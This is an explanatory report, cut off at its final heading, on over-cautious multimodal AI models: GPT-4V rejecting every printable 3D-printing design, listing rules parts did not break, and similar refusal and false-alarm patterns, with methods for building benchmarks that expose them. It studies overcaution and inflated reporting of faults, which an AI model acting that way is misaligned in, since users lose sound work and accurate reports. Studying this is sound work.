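# Over-cautious verdicts from multimodal AI models: predicting failure for every design and listing rules that are not broken

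## What over-caution means, and why rejecting everything can look safe

A multimodal AI model takes images as well as text as input, so people can use it to check things. An engineer might send it a drawing of a part and a list of 3D-printing rules and ask whether the part will print successfully, or a site manager might send a photograph and ask whether anything in it is dangerous. Some models are over-cautious, meaning that they report violations, hazards or failures more often than these occur, and more often than the consequences of a mistake would justify. Over-caution is easy to overlook because a checker that lets nothing bad through looks like a good one.

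A factory inspector who rejects every part gives no information about which parts are faulty. If one part in ten is faulty, a part taken from the reject bin has a one-in-ten chance of being faulty, the same as before the inspection. But a manager who counts only customer complaints will think the inspector is doing an excellent job, because no faulty part ever reaches a customer.

People who test AI models can make the manager's mistake. In *EviSafe*, Li and Liu (2026) object that safety benchmarks for image-reading models typically score only whether the model's final response is to refuse, warn or comply. A warning then looks safe whether or not the model noticed the hazard in the picture.

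### Four outcomes and four rates

A yes/no check on an item that is either faulty or sound can end in four ways. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an international guide to inspection by measurement, has a worked example with convenient numbers. A machine makes precision resistors, about 10% of which fall outside the permitted range, and a fast but slightly inaccurate meter checks each one. An average batch of 100 comes out like this:

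| | Faulty resistors (10) | Sound resistors (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Check reports a violation | 9 (true positives) | 7 (false positives, or false alarms) |
| Check reports none | 1 (false negative, or miss) | 83 (true negatives) |

These counts give four rates. *Sensitivity*, which computer scientists usually call recall, is the share of faulty items that the check flags, here 9 of 10, or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of sound items that it clears, 83 of 90, or 92%. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are faulty, 9 of 16, or 56%. The *base rate* is the share of all items that are faulty, 10 of 100, or 10%.

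An inspector who rejects everything in the same batch has a sensitivity of 100%, which is higher than the meter's, but a specificity of zero and a precision of 10%. Anyone who looks only at sensitivity will therefore prefer the inspector to the meter, and sensitivity is all that a test made up entirely of faulty parts can measure.

It is no accident that the inspector's precision equals the base rate. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general relation (in medicine precision goes by the name "positive predictive value" and the base rate by "prevalence"):

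$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{base rate})}$$

When sensitivity is 1 and specificity is 0, the right-hand side equals the base rate. Readers can therefore quickly check any high sensitivity figure by looking at how far precision rises above the base rate.

A test can catch nearly every case of a disease even though a positive result barely raises the chance that someone has it. Monaghan and colleagues describe 2,162 men who had a biopsy for suspected prostate cancer, 499 of whom (23%) had a clinically significant cancer. A measure based on a blood test flagged 489 of those 499, a sensitivity of 98%, but it also flagged 1,400 of the 1,663 men without such a cancer. Its precision, the share of flagged men who had the disease, was therefore 26%, only slightly above the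 23% rate in the whole group. Precision also depends on the base rate, even when the test stays the same. If only 10 of the 2,162 men had had the cancer, precision would have been about half of one percent.

### Which answer counts as positive

In this report, "positive" means that the model reports a violation or hazard, much as a positive medical test indicates disease. A false positive is a false alarm, and a false negative is a violation or hazard that the model misses.

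The wording of a question can confuse readers about which errors are false positives. In *From Concept to Manufacturing*, Picard, Edwards and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4V (an OpenAI model that reads images) a chart of design rules and a drawing of a part, then asked "will the print be successful?" The model answered "no" in all 60 queries, although half of them concerned printable parts. Each wrong "no" is a false positive under the convention used here, but a reader who takes "yes" as the positive answer will count it as a false negative.

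Sensitivity and specificity also swap depending on what "positive" means. If it means a reported violation, a model that rejects every design has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. If it means a predicted success, the two values are reversed, and someone could truthfully advertise the model as having no false positives.

These terms are easy to confuse because respectable sources differ on which answer counts as positive. In the inspection guide, a positive result is a pass, so OIML gives "false positive" as another name for accepting a faulty item and "false negative" for rejecting a sound one. Neither usage is wrong, but a model's false-negative rate means little unless the reader knows which answer was counted as positive. It is often simplest to ask how many sound items the model rejected and how many faulty ones it passed.

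### Calibration, strict and loose

People often describe an over-cautious model as "badly calibrated". Strictly, calibration is a property of probabilities. If a model is calibrated, about 10 in 100 of the cases to which it assigns a 10% risk go wrong. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish several grades of calibration. The least demanding, mean calibration, compares only the average predicted risk with the overall rate of events.

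Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is how well a model's answers distinguish faulty items from sound ones. A model that assigned a 10% risk to every part in the imagined factory would be calibrated but useless for finding the faulty ones. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart surgery, points out that a model can also discriminate perfectly while all its probabilities are too high.

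Van Calster and colleagues give an example in which the difference matters a good deal. Two models for predicting heart disease discriminated about equally well in a validation study of two million British patients. (They scored 0.771 and 0.776 on the usual measure, which is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random person who falls ill than to a random person who does not.) One was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. With a treatment cut-off of 20% risk, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the other selected 206, nearly twice as many, only because its probabilities were inflated.

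In its loose sense, "calibrate" means "adjust until it behaves better". Picard and colleagues use it this way when they propose that future research "calibrate GPT-4V's cautious approach" so that the model can tell printable designs from unprintable ones. That ability is discrimination, however, and calibration in the strict sense cannot supply it. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, notes that even Expected Calibration Error, a common measure for language models, mixes a model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with its general tendency to sound confident or cautious.

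Strict calibration doesn't apply to a model that answers only "yes" or "no", because there are no probabilities to test. The nearest substitute, by analogy with mean calibration, is to compare the model's rejection rate with the true failure rate. This comparison is useful but crude. An inspector who rejected ten of the hundred parts at random would match the failure rate exactly, but would on average catch only one faulty part and throw away nine sound ones. A rejection rate above the failure rate can also be intentional, as with the resistor check, which is designed to reject 16 parts when only 10 are faulty.

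### Belief, threshold and discrimination

A high rejection rate can have at least three causes: the checker may estimate that failure is likely, it may warn even at a low probability of failure because misses have serious consequences, or it may be unable to tell sound items from faulty ones.

Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, use the example of a doctor deciding whether a patient has cancer. The doctor starts with an estimate of how likely cancer is, which is higher if the patient smokes. The doctor also weighs the outcomes. A false diagnosis causes stress and expense, but a missed cancer can kill. The evidence is noisy, since X-rays are blurry and a lump is hard to judge by touch. Locke and Robinson apply signal detection theory, in which each case produces some amount of evidence for cancer, and noise makes the amounts for healthy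 and sick patients overlap. The doctor reports cancer whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups relative to the noise, and moving the threshold doesn't change it.

The prostate data show the effect of changing only the threshold. At the cut-off described above, sensitivity was 98% and specificity 16%. A stricter cut-off, which flags only men with higher readings, gave 72% sensitivity and 57% specificity. A looser one gave 99.6% and 3%, Monaghan and colleagues report, which is close to the results of the inspector who rejects everything. The measurements were the same in all three cases, so they still contained the information missing from the verdicts at the loosest cut-off, and raising the cut-off would have recovered it.

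A low threshold can be justified. In the resistor example, the permitted range is 1,499.8 to 1,500.2 ohms, but the check accepts only readings between 1,499.82 and 1,500.18. This safety margin, or guard band, helps to cut the share of faulty resistors among those shipped from 10% to about 1%, but 7 of the 16 rejects, or 44%, are sound. Where a false accusation is the worse mistake, the margin goes on the other side of the limit. OIML also calculates that police using a particular radar should ticket drivers only from a reading of about 107 km/h in a 100 km/h zone if they want to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding. Whether a verdict is over-cautious therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

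Now suppose that three models each reject all hundred parts in the factory.

- One gives every part at least an 80% chance of failure and rejects anything above 50%. Its beliefs are wrong.
- Another gives most sound parts a 3% chance and most faulty ones 60%, but rejects anything above 1%. Its beliefs are reasonable and its threshold is far too low.
- The last can see no difference between the parts, gives each of them 10%, and rejects anything above 5%.

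The two models give identical verdicts but need different repairs. Raising the threshold to 20% would make the model with reasonable beliefs a good inspector. The same change would make the model that sees no difference pass everything, including the ten faulty parts it had rejected. Poor discrimination does not by itself explain a lean towards rejection, because a model that cannot tell the parts apart could just as well pass them all.

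When an observer gives mixed verdicts on sound and faulty items, signal detection theory can measure how well the observer tells them apart separately from any tendency to favor one verdict. Verdicts alone can't show whether a tendency to reject comes from expecting failure or from fear of missing a fault, because both make the observer report a fault on weaker evidence. If the observer rejects every item, the verdicts also can't show how well it tells sound items from faulty ones.

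There is decent recent evidence that an AI model's leaning towards one answer can vary independently of its ability to tell cases apart, though most of it concerns text. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models know when an action, such as calling a software tool, is warranted. On one benchmark, two models had almost the same balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity), 0.65 and 0.64. One rarely called the tool even when it should have, while the other called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues also tested 44 open models on their own questions, and the twelve that were poor at telling the cases apart ranged from almost never answering "yes" to almost always doing so.

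Dong and colleagues also reversed their question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant "act". For four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent reluctance to act was mostly a preference for the word "No". With a question like "will the print be successful?", such a preference would be indistinguishable from pessimism about the part.

The wording around the question also affects the threshold. Refusing to answer differs from answering wrongly with a warning, but both raise the same measurement problem, and Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied the same analysis to refusals. They varied the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before the user's request, for 13 models. Every model was readier to refuse under prompts that stressed refusal than under prompts that stressed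 answering, while the effects on telling safe requests from unsafe ones were smaller and less consistent. (The three commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra, were tested on only 28 to 30 requests each, so the result rests mainly on the ten open ones.) Experiments in *Represented but misread* (2026) found a similar pattern. In the 14 comparisons where the threshold had room to move, changes meant to bias the responses reliably moved it every time, and moved discrimination in only three. The threshold therefore depends on both the model and its prompt, so a claim that a model is over-cautious is incomplete unless it specifies the prompt.

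Image-reading models differ in whether they more often judge safe images unsafe or miss unsafe ones. *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) tested models on 60 pairs of safe and unsafe images. Gemma-3 judged 22 safe images unsafe and missed 15 unsafe ones, while InternVL3 judged 8 safe images unsafe and missed 39 unsafe ones.

### Uniform rejection and over-listing

Over-caution takes two forms that need separate treatment. In *uniform rejection*, the extreme case of the imagined inspector, the model gives a negative verdict on every item, sound or faulty.

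*Over-listing* occurs when a model is asked which rules an item breaks and names rules that the item does not break. GPT-4V did this too, typically naming several rules for parts that broke only one. A model can over-list even when its verdict is correct. Suppose a part breaks one rule of ten, and the model correctly says it will not print but lists all ten rules as broken. A marker who checks only whether the list includes the real violation will give the model full credit, although the other nine are false alarms and the designer still does not know what to fix.

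The two forms can occur together. If a model rejects a sound part and must then list the rules that the part breaks, every rule it lists is a false alarm, because the part breaks none.

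## The 3D-printing test in which GPT-4V rejected every part

OpenAI released GPT-4V on September 25, 2023. Within two months, Picard and colleagues, an engineering group at MIT, had asked it more than a thousand design questions and posted the results. GPT-4V did well on some tasks, such as judging which product sketches resemble each other, but in the 3D-printing test it rejected every part. OpenAI has replaced the model several times since, but the result remains a very clear example of uniform rejection and is harder to explain than it first appears.

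### How the test worked

The group took its rules from a chart by Hubs, a company that makes parts to order. Ten of the rules apply to fused deposition modeling (FDM), the common kind of 3D printing that builds parts from layers of melted plastic. One rule, for example, sets a minimum thickness of 0.8 mm for supported walls. For each rule, the group designed one part that breaks it and a corrected version that breaks none of the rules. All twenty drawings include dimensions.

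The group then printed the ten sound parts, and all ten came out successfully. This check is useful because the chart contains rules of thumb with known exceptions. The paper doesn't describe printing the other ten, so "faulty" here means that a part breaks a rule in the chart, and a good printer might have printed some of them successfully.

The group started a new chat for each query, so GPT-4V could not repeat an earlier answer. Each time, they gave it the chart, one drawing and a prompt. In the prompt, they numbered the chart's column headings from 1 to 11. There were only 10 FDM rules, so one heading was never the right answer. They told GPT-4V that the user would print without support material, the temporary scaffolding that holds up overhanging sections, and that a face marked in green would sit on the print bed. GPT-4V could ignore fit with other parts, and could ignore strict tolerances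 unless the drawing gave them. They then asked whether, going by the rules, the print would succeed. GPT-4V had to answer only "yes" or "no" and, after a "no", concisely list the numbers of the rules that the part broke. The group asked about each part three times, for a total of 60 queries.

### What GPT-4V answered

GPT-4V answered "no" 60 times. It was therefore right in all 30 queries about faulty parts and wrong in all 30 about sound ones.

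Its lists of broken rules varied more. These are the results for the ten faulty parts, with the three trials in order:

| Faulty part | Named the broken rule? | Wrong rules named | Score in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no, no, no | 4, 3, 5 | −3, −2, −4 |
| B | yes, no, yes | 1, 2, 2 | 1, −2, 0 |
| C | yes, yes, yes | 2, 1, 3 | 0, 1, −1 |
| D | no, no, no | 3, 3, 3 | −2, −2, −2 |
| E | yes, yes, yes | 1, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 0 |
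| F | yes, yes, yes | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| G | yes, yes, yes | 2, 4, 2 | 0, −2, 0 |
| H | no, no, no | 2, 1, 3 | −1, 0, −2 |
| I | no, no, no | 2, 3, 2 | −1, −2, −1 |
| J | no, no, no | 1, 2, 2 | 0, −1, −1 |

GPT-4V named the broken rule in all three attempts for four parts, in two attempts for part B, and in none for the other five. Asking three times therefore added little, because the results mostly agreed.

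The two sample answers in the paper give some reason to doubt that GPT-4V identified what was wrong with parts C, E, F and G. For part C, it named overhangs (surfaces with nothing beneath them) and horizontal bridges (spans between two supports), and one of the two was right. For part M, which is sound, it named overhangs, bridges and holes. If GPT-4V named overhangs and bridges for most parts, it would get credit whenever one of them happened to be the real problem. The prompt may have encouraged this by mentioning that there would be no support material. Two answers aren't enough to establish such a habit. Counting the rules that GPT-4V named for the sound parts would show whether it had one, but the published table leaves those rules out.

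### How a score can fall below zero

Picard and colleagues gave one point for a correct verdict. For a faulty part, they gave another point if the answer included the rule the part broke, and subtracted one for each rule it listed that the part had not broken. A perfect model would score 90, with two points for each of the 30 queries about faulty parts and one for each of the 30 about sound parts. In its third answer about part A, GPT-4V earned one point for saying "no" but missed the broken rule and lost five points for wrong ones, so it scored −4. Its total for the whole test was −22.

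The total of −22 out of 90 shows that GPT-4V did badly, but not that it rejected every part. A model that answered "no" every time and listed no rules would score 30, and so would a model that answered "yes" every time. GPT-4V finished 52 points lower only because of the rules it listed for the faulty parts. Rules listed for sound parts did not affect the score, so GPT-4V lost no points for the three imaginary violations in part M.

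### Slips in the published figures

GPT-4V identified the broken rule in 13 of 30 queries according to the paper's text, but in 14 according to its table.

The score for the second trial of part B also doesn't add up. GPT-4V earned one point for the verdict and none for the rule, and lost two for wrong rules, which makes −1, but the table gives −2. If the score is wrong, the total should be −21. If GPT-4V named three wrong rules, the total of −22 is right. Neither correction would reduce the number of "yes" entries from 14 to 13, and changing one of them to "no" would make the score in a different row wrong, so there are probably two separate errors.

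The text's claim that GPT-4V "always maintains that multiple design rules are broken" is also too strong. According to the table, two answers (the second about part H and the first about part J) each named only one rule, and it was the wrong one.

All of this was already in the first preprint of November 2023. Picard and colleagues published the paper in *Artificial Intelligence Review* in July 2025, and the table there is worth checking before quoting 13 or 14. The main findings hold with either number. GPT-4V found the broken rule less than half the time. Each of its 30 answers about faulty parts included at least one rule that the part did not break, so the group's conclusion that GPT-4V never got an answer fully right stands.

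### Was GPT-4V being cautious?

The researchers suggest that the constant "no" "likely reflects a cautious posture" and that the long lists of rules could reflect the same thing. This interpretation is reasonable, since GPT-4V was also cautious in other tests. When asked to compare several design sketches in a scoring chart, it responded that it could not judge qualities such as ease of handling without physically using the products.

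Another possible explanation is that GPT-4V could not read the drawings well enough to apply the rules. In another of the group's tests, it was shown a drawing of a block with a blind hole, which stops partway through the material, and in eight of nine attempts it described a hole that went all the way through. Once told the hole was blind, it copied all five dimensions from the drawing every time, but gave them all the right names in only six of nine attempts. So it could read the numbers but had trouble working out what they measured, which most of the printing rules require. It also averaged 16% on a test of mentally rotating mechanical parts, where guessing would give 20%.

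But poor reading can't be the whole explanation, because a checker that cannot tell parts apart could just as well pass them all, as the imagined factory showed. Something must also have pushed GPT-4V towards rejecting parts.

The form of the question may have been enough. A part passes only if it meets every rule, so small doubts add up. Suppose that a checker is 93% sure, independently, that a part meets each of ten rules. The chance that it meets all ten is

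$$0.93^{10} \approx 0.48,$$

so the checker's best guess is "no", although it thinks that each individual rule is very probably met. It does not need to be afraid of missing a fault. Going by the blind-hole test, GPT-4V had good reason to be much less than 93% sure.

The strict answer format could have made this worse. Elsewhere GPT-4V often hedged, cited problems with image resolution or asked for more information. Here it had to answer in one word, and "yes" would have meant approving the whole part. After a "no" it also had to list broken rules, whether or not it had found any, so an unsure model following these instructions would list rules it only suspected were broken.

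Long lists need not be a sign of caution either. The group also gave GPT-4V a chart of materials and asked which fell within set limits on density and stiffness. In all three attempts it named at least one material outside the limits and left out copper alloys, which qualified. Like the printing task, this one involved comparing numbers with limits on a chart, but recommending an unsuitable material is not cautious.

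### The bridge test

If GPT-4V rejected printable parts out of caution, one would expect it to be at least as cautious about bridges. Picard and colleagues showed it 23 photographs of concrete from bridges, five of which contained no defects, and asked about each three times. The prompt told GPT-4V that it was assessing the bridge's structural safety and asked which of five defects it could see. It also mentioned that there might be none. GPT-4V declined to answer 12 of the 69 queries, citing image resolution or safety, or simply stating that it could not help. The other 57 came out as follows (the group gives the raw counts, from which the percentages follow):

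| Defect | Answers where it was present | Answers that reported it | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cracks | 14 | 35 | 79% | 44% |
| Spalling (broken-off concrete) | 19 | 14 | 58% | 92% |
| Efflorescence (salt deposits) | 15 | 7 | 20% | 90% |
| Exposed reinforcing bars | 15 | 14 | 60% | 88% |
| Corrosion stains | 21 | 25 | 71% | 72% |

GPT-4V reported cracks too often. Only 11 of its 35 reports of cracks were right, a precision of 31%. Cracks were present in 25% of the answered queries, so a report of cracks was barely informative. The group suggests that GPT-4V may have had more knowledge of cracks than of other defects, or may have over-reported them because missing one in a bridge could be dangerous.

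The safety explanation does not fit the other defects well. GPT-4V missed efflorescence in 12 of 15 cases, perhaps because salt deposits did not seem alarming. But it also missed exposed reinforcing bars in 6 of 15 cases and spalling in 8 of 19, and it seems unlikely that a nervous inspector would let either pass. Familiarity is a better explanation because it could plausibly help GPT-4V recognize one defect more often than the rest.

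GPT-4V also judged some photographs to be free of defects. It answered 14 of the 69 queries completely correctly: 7 of the 15 about photographs without defects and 7 of the 54 about photographs with defects. The group suggests that GPT-4V may have been better at recognizing the absence of defects than at naming them. That is possible, but clean photographs were also easier to get completely right, because the model had only to report no defects, whereas a photograph with two defects required it to name both and no others. In one sample answer about a clean photograph, GPT-4V wrote that it could not clearly identify any defect and attributed this to the resolution and perspective, which is weaker than saying there were none.

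Even so, the bridge test is evidence against a general habit of predicting the worst, because GPT-4V reported nothing wrong in some cases even though the stakes in the prompt were far higher than a failed 3D print. The bridge test used photographs instead of drawings and asked for an open list instead of a verdict, among other differences, so comparing the two tests can't show which difference mattered. One possible explanation is that the bridge prompt explicitly allowed GPT-4V to find nothing wrong.

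### The sketches and "none of the above"

The group found another sign of caution in a test using ten student sketches of devices for frothing milk. GPT-4V had to match each sketch to its description, choosing from three descriptions and "none of the above". With the students' handwritten notes visible, it got all ten right in each of three trials. When the group removed the notes, GPT-4V averaged 5.3 out of ten, and 11 of its 14 mistakes were "none of the above". When the group removed that option too, the average rose to 7.

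"None of the above" was always a wrong answer, because the correct description was always among the choices. Picard and colleagues interpret GPT-4V's choice of it as an attempt to avoid a wrong answer, but the choice would be cautious only if GPT-4V treated it as a way of declining to answer. Because rejection was never correct, the test also can't show whether a model rejects at the right times.

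GPT-4V's answers in the first trial, which the paper gives in full, suggest that it often rejected all the descriptions when it could not tell which one was right. It chose "none of the above" for four sketches. Without that option, it matched one of the four correctly and two wrongly, and for the last it answered "D", although the list stopped at C. (In a printed example of such an answer, the option D it invented was a person looking at a computer.) Some of the sketches were hard. One looks like a cup of milk, but its description is "Centrifuge of milk".

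This pattern would also explain the printing results. GPT-4V could not work out whether the parts met the rules, and when it was unsure whether something fitted, it tended to answer that it didn't. This seems the most likely explanation, but 60 identical verdicts can't confirm it, just as identical verdicts couldn't distinguish between the models that rejected everything in the imagined factory. It is fair to call the answers cautious, but we can only guess that caution is why GPT-4V gave them.

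### Whether later models do the same

No one seems to have published a rerun of the printing test on a later model. Picard and colleagues later added a second model to their study, the open-source LLaVA 1.6 34B, but it could take only one image at a time, and the printing test needs two, the chart and the drawing. The project page offers the printing dataset to other researchers and lists no newer results.

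The closest tests cover different tasks. *DesignQA* tests whether models can understand and apply the rulebook of a student race-car competition, using text, images of computer models and engineering drawings. In *TechMB*, Kunz gave small image-reading models technical drawings and asked them about manufacturability. The models showed some ability to extract text and interpret technical terms but struggled to reason about how to make the part. GPT-4V had similar trouble with the blind hole.

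*CivilCADBench* (2026), a test built on the drawings of real infrastructure projects, found that leading models can now reproduce what a drawing shows, although they still do much worse at organizing the content into layers or designing a new page. If GPT-4V rejected parts mainly because it could not read the drawings, a current model might do much better on the same twenty parts. Better reading might not be enough if the cause was the wording of the question or a tendency to answer "no".

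Some recent 3D-printing systems avoid the problem by not asking a model to judge geometry from a picture. *AgentsCAD* (George, Keefe and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed geometric rule to flag overhangs before a language model proposes changes to the part. An image-reading model only inspects pictures of the result. In *Task-Driven 3D Printability Assistance via Geometry- and Knowledge-Grounded LLM Reasoning* (Du, Zheng and Zhang, 2026), software measures the part, computes its risks and passes these to a language model, which recommends materials and settings. In that paper's trials, 75% of 96 prints succeeded, but this rate can't reveal over-caution because it doesn't count sound parts that the system would have turned away.

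There is no good evidence that today's models reject every printable part, or that they have stopped doing so. Repeating the test would take little work, since it needs only twenty drawings, a chart and one prompt. But the paper and its examples have been public since 2023, and a newer model may have been trained on them, so it would be safer to use new drawings.

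## Building a test set that exposes uniform rejection

Anyone who repeats the printing test with new drawings first has to decide how many of the parts should be sound, because a model that rejects every part can get an excellent score if most of them are faulty.

### Include enough sound items

Suppose that 80 of 100 designs are faulty and a model rejects all 100. It is right 80 times, so its accuracy is 80%. Its F1 score, a popular measure that combines precision and sensitivity (recall) in one number, is

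$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.8 \times 1}{0.8 + 1} \approx 0.89.$$

If only 20 designs are faulty, exactly the same behavior earns 20% and 0.33.

| Faulty items in 100 | Rejecting everything: accuracy | Rejecting everything: F1 | Passing everything: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 0.89 | 20% |
| 50 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |
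| 20 | 20% | 0.33 | 80% |

An even split between passing and failing designs is usually best, because neither constant answer then beats a coin flip on accuracy. Rejecting everything still gets an F1 of 0.67 for detecting failures, which many readers would take for a mediocre but real ability. Whatever the split, testers should calculate what "always reject" and "always pass" would score and publish both figures beside the model's. If the split is uneven, quoting 50% for random guessing is not enough.

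### Make the sound items resemble the faulty ones

If every photograph of a violation shows scaffolding and every photograph without one shows an office, a model can get a perfect score by flagging scaffolding. Once deployed, it will flag every building site. The items without violations should therefore be near misses, which look like violations but are not.

It is easy to make pairs of designs that differ only in whether they break a rule. If the rule requires walls at least 0.8 mm thick, one drawing can have a 0.7 mm wall and the other a 0.9 mm wall, with everything else the same. Picard and colleagues built their ten pairs of parts in roughly this way. A model that cannot detect small differences in a drawing will fail on such pairs whether it tends to accept or reject designs, so it helps to add some pairs with larger differences.

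A tester can pair photographs taken by the same camera at different times. A fixed camera in a warehouse might photograph an exit when it is blocked and again when it is clear. These pictures are real, but the lighting, goods and people also change between them, and the tester may wait a long time for a violation.

Editing gives more control. *SafetyPairs* (Helbling, Palaskar and colleagues, 2025) started with images that broke a written safety policy and used an image-editing model to remove only the offending feature. GPT-4o then answered a few yes/no questions about each result to check that only the intended change had been made. 72% of the edits failed this check, and the researchers rejected 23% of the rest. About a fifth of the edits survived, and the final set had 1,510 pairs.

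The group made these pairs only by turning unsafe images into safe ones, because that looked more realistic than the reverse. Since only the safe images are edited, a model could get the labels right by detecting traces of editing, without understanding the policy.

The near misses mostly didn't provoke more false alarms, though I'd expect them to. All eight models in the main comparison were less accurate on the pairs than on the ordinary images of the source dataset, by up to five percentage points. But the published precision and recall imply that the share of safe images wrongly flagged rose noticeably only for GPT-4o, from about 10% to 13%. For the other seven it stayed about the same or fell, and they lost accuracy because they missed more unsafe images. A likely reason is that the edits often removed the alarming object itself, such as a gun, so a model that reacts to guns would no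 longer be prompted to flag the image.

A test for over-caution needs items that have no problem but still contain objects likely to make a model report one. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) pasted the same worker near an excavator and far from it, so that both images were edited. Two models wrongly flagged 74% and 100% of the scenes where the worker was far away.

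### Establish the truth independently

The tester needs to determine, without relying on the model being tested or one like it, which items are sound. Three good ways to do this are building the item, running a formal solver, and asking several experts.

Making the part, as Picard and colleagues did with their ten good designs, is the most direct way to find out whether it will print, but it is slow and doesn't show whether the part breaks a rule of thumb. The tester has to choose which of these two questions to ask the model.

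A solver is much faster when someone has already written the rules as logic. Draco, a system for judging charts, contains 206 such rules, taken from research on design and perception. *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Principles?* (Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used 57 of them, keeping only those that a solver could check from a chart's specification. A program generated charts from 21 data tables, randomly choosing the chart type and which columns to show as position, color or size. The solver, Clingo, then listed the rules each chart broke.

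Random charts break a few common rules again and again, so the group filtered them. Let $p_i$ be the share of all violations so far that fall under rule $i$, and let $u_i = 1/57$ be the share it would have if all rules were equally common. The filter tracks the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{u_i},$$

which is zero when the shares are equal and grows as they become lopsided. The program keeps any new chart that lowers $D$. It keeps one that raises $D$ by an amount $d$ only with probability $e^{-d/0.0001}$, which is 37% for a rise of 0.0001 and practically nil for a rise of 0.001. The finished set has 2,000 charts with 12,858 violations, or about 6.4 per chart.

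This filter balances the rules against each other, but not sound charts against faulty ones. The set may not contain any sound charts. Some of the 57 rules are mild preferences that Draco uses to rank alternatives, and one of them counts against any ordinary scatter plot, because it applies to points plotted on two continuous axes. Another is worded so that it applies to every chart that encodes anything at all. If the labels follow that wording, a model that finds something wrong with every chart is never wrong to do so. The group also reports roughly 200 examples of each rule, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that all 2,000 charts break, so the labels are worth checking before anyone reuses them. The prompts allow an empty list, but this is little help if an empty list is never correct.

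The set is still useful for studying over-listing, because most charts obey most of the rules. To test for uniform rejection, one could keep only the firm rules and generate charts that break none of them.

A solver's labels are also less reliable when the rule it applies differs from the rule given to the model. ChatGPT translated the constraints into English, and one member of the team reviewed the result. The models received at most 50 rows of each data table, but one rule concerns axes with more than 50 distinct values and another concerns more than 100, so the excerpt alone can't show whether a design breaks either rule. Sinnona, Bonás and colleagues (2026) point out in a companion paper, *Do Large Language Models Understand Data Visualization Rules?*, that adding rules is also laborious because an expert has to write and debug each one by hand.

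There is usually no solver for workplace photographs, and the danger in a scene shouldn't be tested by staging an accident, so the labels have to come from experts. Several experts should label each item separately, before they see the model's verdict or each other's, because a confident list of hazards is hard to ignore after reading it. Items they disagree on don't belong in the clearly sound or clearly faulty groups.

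### Ask in both directions and allow "cannot tell"

Asking the reverse question in a fresh chat helps distinguish an expectation of faults from the preference for the word "no" that Dong and colleagues found in some models.

| The model's habit | "Does it comply?" | "Does it violate a rule?" |
|---|---|---|
| Expects faults | No | Yes |
| Favors the word "no" | No | No |
| Favors the word "yes" | Yes | Yes |

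One set of questions in the benchmark *DesignQA* asks whether a named car component is visible in a close-up image, and the right answer is "no" exactly half the time. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus said "no" in 28 of the 30 cases that the paper counts, and its accuracy over the whole set was 50%. The researchers suggest that this may reflect "a cautious stance". But saying that a steering rack is not in the picture doesn't warn of anything, so a preference for "no" or a failure to recognize components would explain the result at least as well.

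The test should also let models answer "cannot tell". Without that option, an unsure model has to guess, and the tester cannot distinguish a guess from a judgment. Some items should be undecidable, such as a drawing that lacks the one dimension the rule depends on. Otherwise "cannot tell" is always wrong, like "none of the above" in the milk-frother test. Testers should count these answers separately for sound, faulty and undecidable items, because a model can avoid every false alarm by always answering "cannot tell".

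### Choose the sample size

GPT-4V rejected all ten sound parts, so its measured specificity was zero. How high could its true specificity have been? If a model clears a share $s$ of sound designs, the chance that it rejects ten independently chosen ones in a row is $(1-s)^{10}$. Setting this to 5% gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

$$s = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

A model that clears a quarter of all sound designs would still reject ten out of ten about once in 18 tries. Ten sound designs are therefore enough to show that something is badly wrong, but not that the model rejects everything.

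The sample size is the number of different designs, so the bound should be calculated from the ten parts. Using the 30 queries instead would wrongly lower it to about 10%. Asking about one design three times mostly measures the model's consistency, which is useful to know. But if the three answers always agree, 30 queries hold no more information about other designs than ten do. Ten frames from one camera or ten edits of one photograph have the same limitation.

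If a model rejects every sound design in the test, the test needs 29 different sound designs to push the upper bound on its acceptance rate below 10%, and 59 to push it below 5%. The same calculation applies to a claim that a model does not raise false alarms. If it clears ten sound designs out of ten, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26%, and it would need to clear 59 out of 59 to support a claim of less than 5%.

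Most models will fall in between, where the uncertainty is larger than people often expect. If a model rejects 12 of 40 sound designs, the usual 95% interval for its false-alarm rate runs from about 18% to 45%. Testers need to count faulty designs separately, because even a thousand of them would add no information about specificity.

### Record the base rate expected in use

An even split of faulty and sound items is good for testing but rarely matches real work, and precision depends on the base rate. A model with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity has a precision of 82% when half the items are faulty, but only 19% when 5% are. Testers should therefore report the base rate they expect in use and the source of that estimate, so that readers can recalculate precision for their own case.

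The estimate should come from the kind of items the model will see. First drafts break more rules than finished designs, and almost every part in an archive of rejects breaks at least one. How often each rule is broken also matters. When Sinnona and colleagues ran their solver on 307 charts posted on GitHub, the charts broke only 16 of the 57 rules. The group computed its scores for those charts over the 16 rules alone, understandably, since nobody can measure sensitivity to a violation that never occurs. But the other 41 rules were ideal for finding false alarms, because any reported violation of them would have been wrong.

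### Auditing DesignQA

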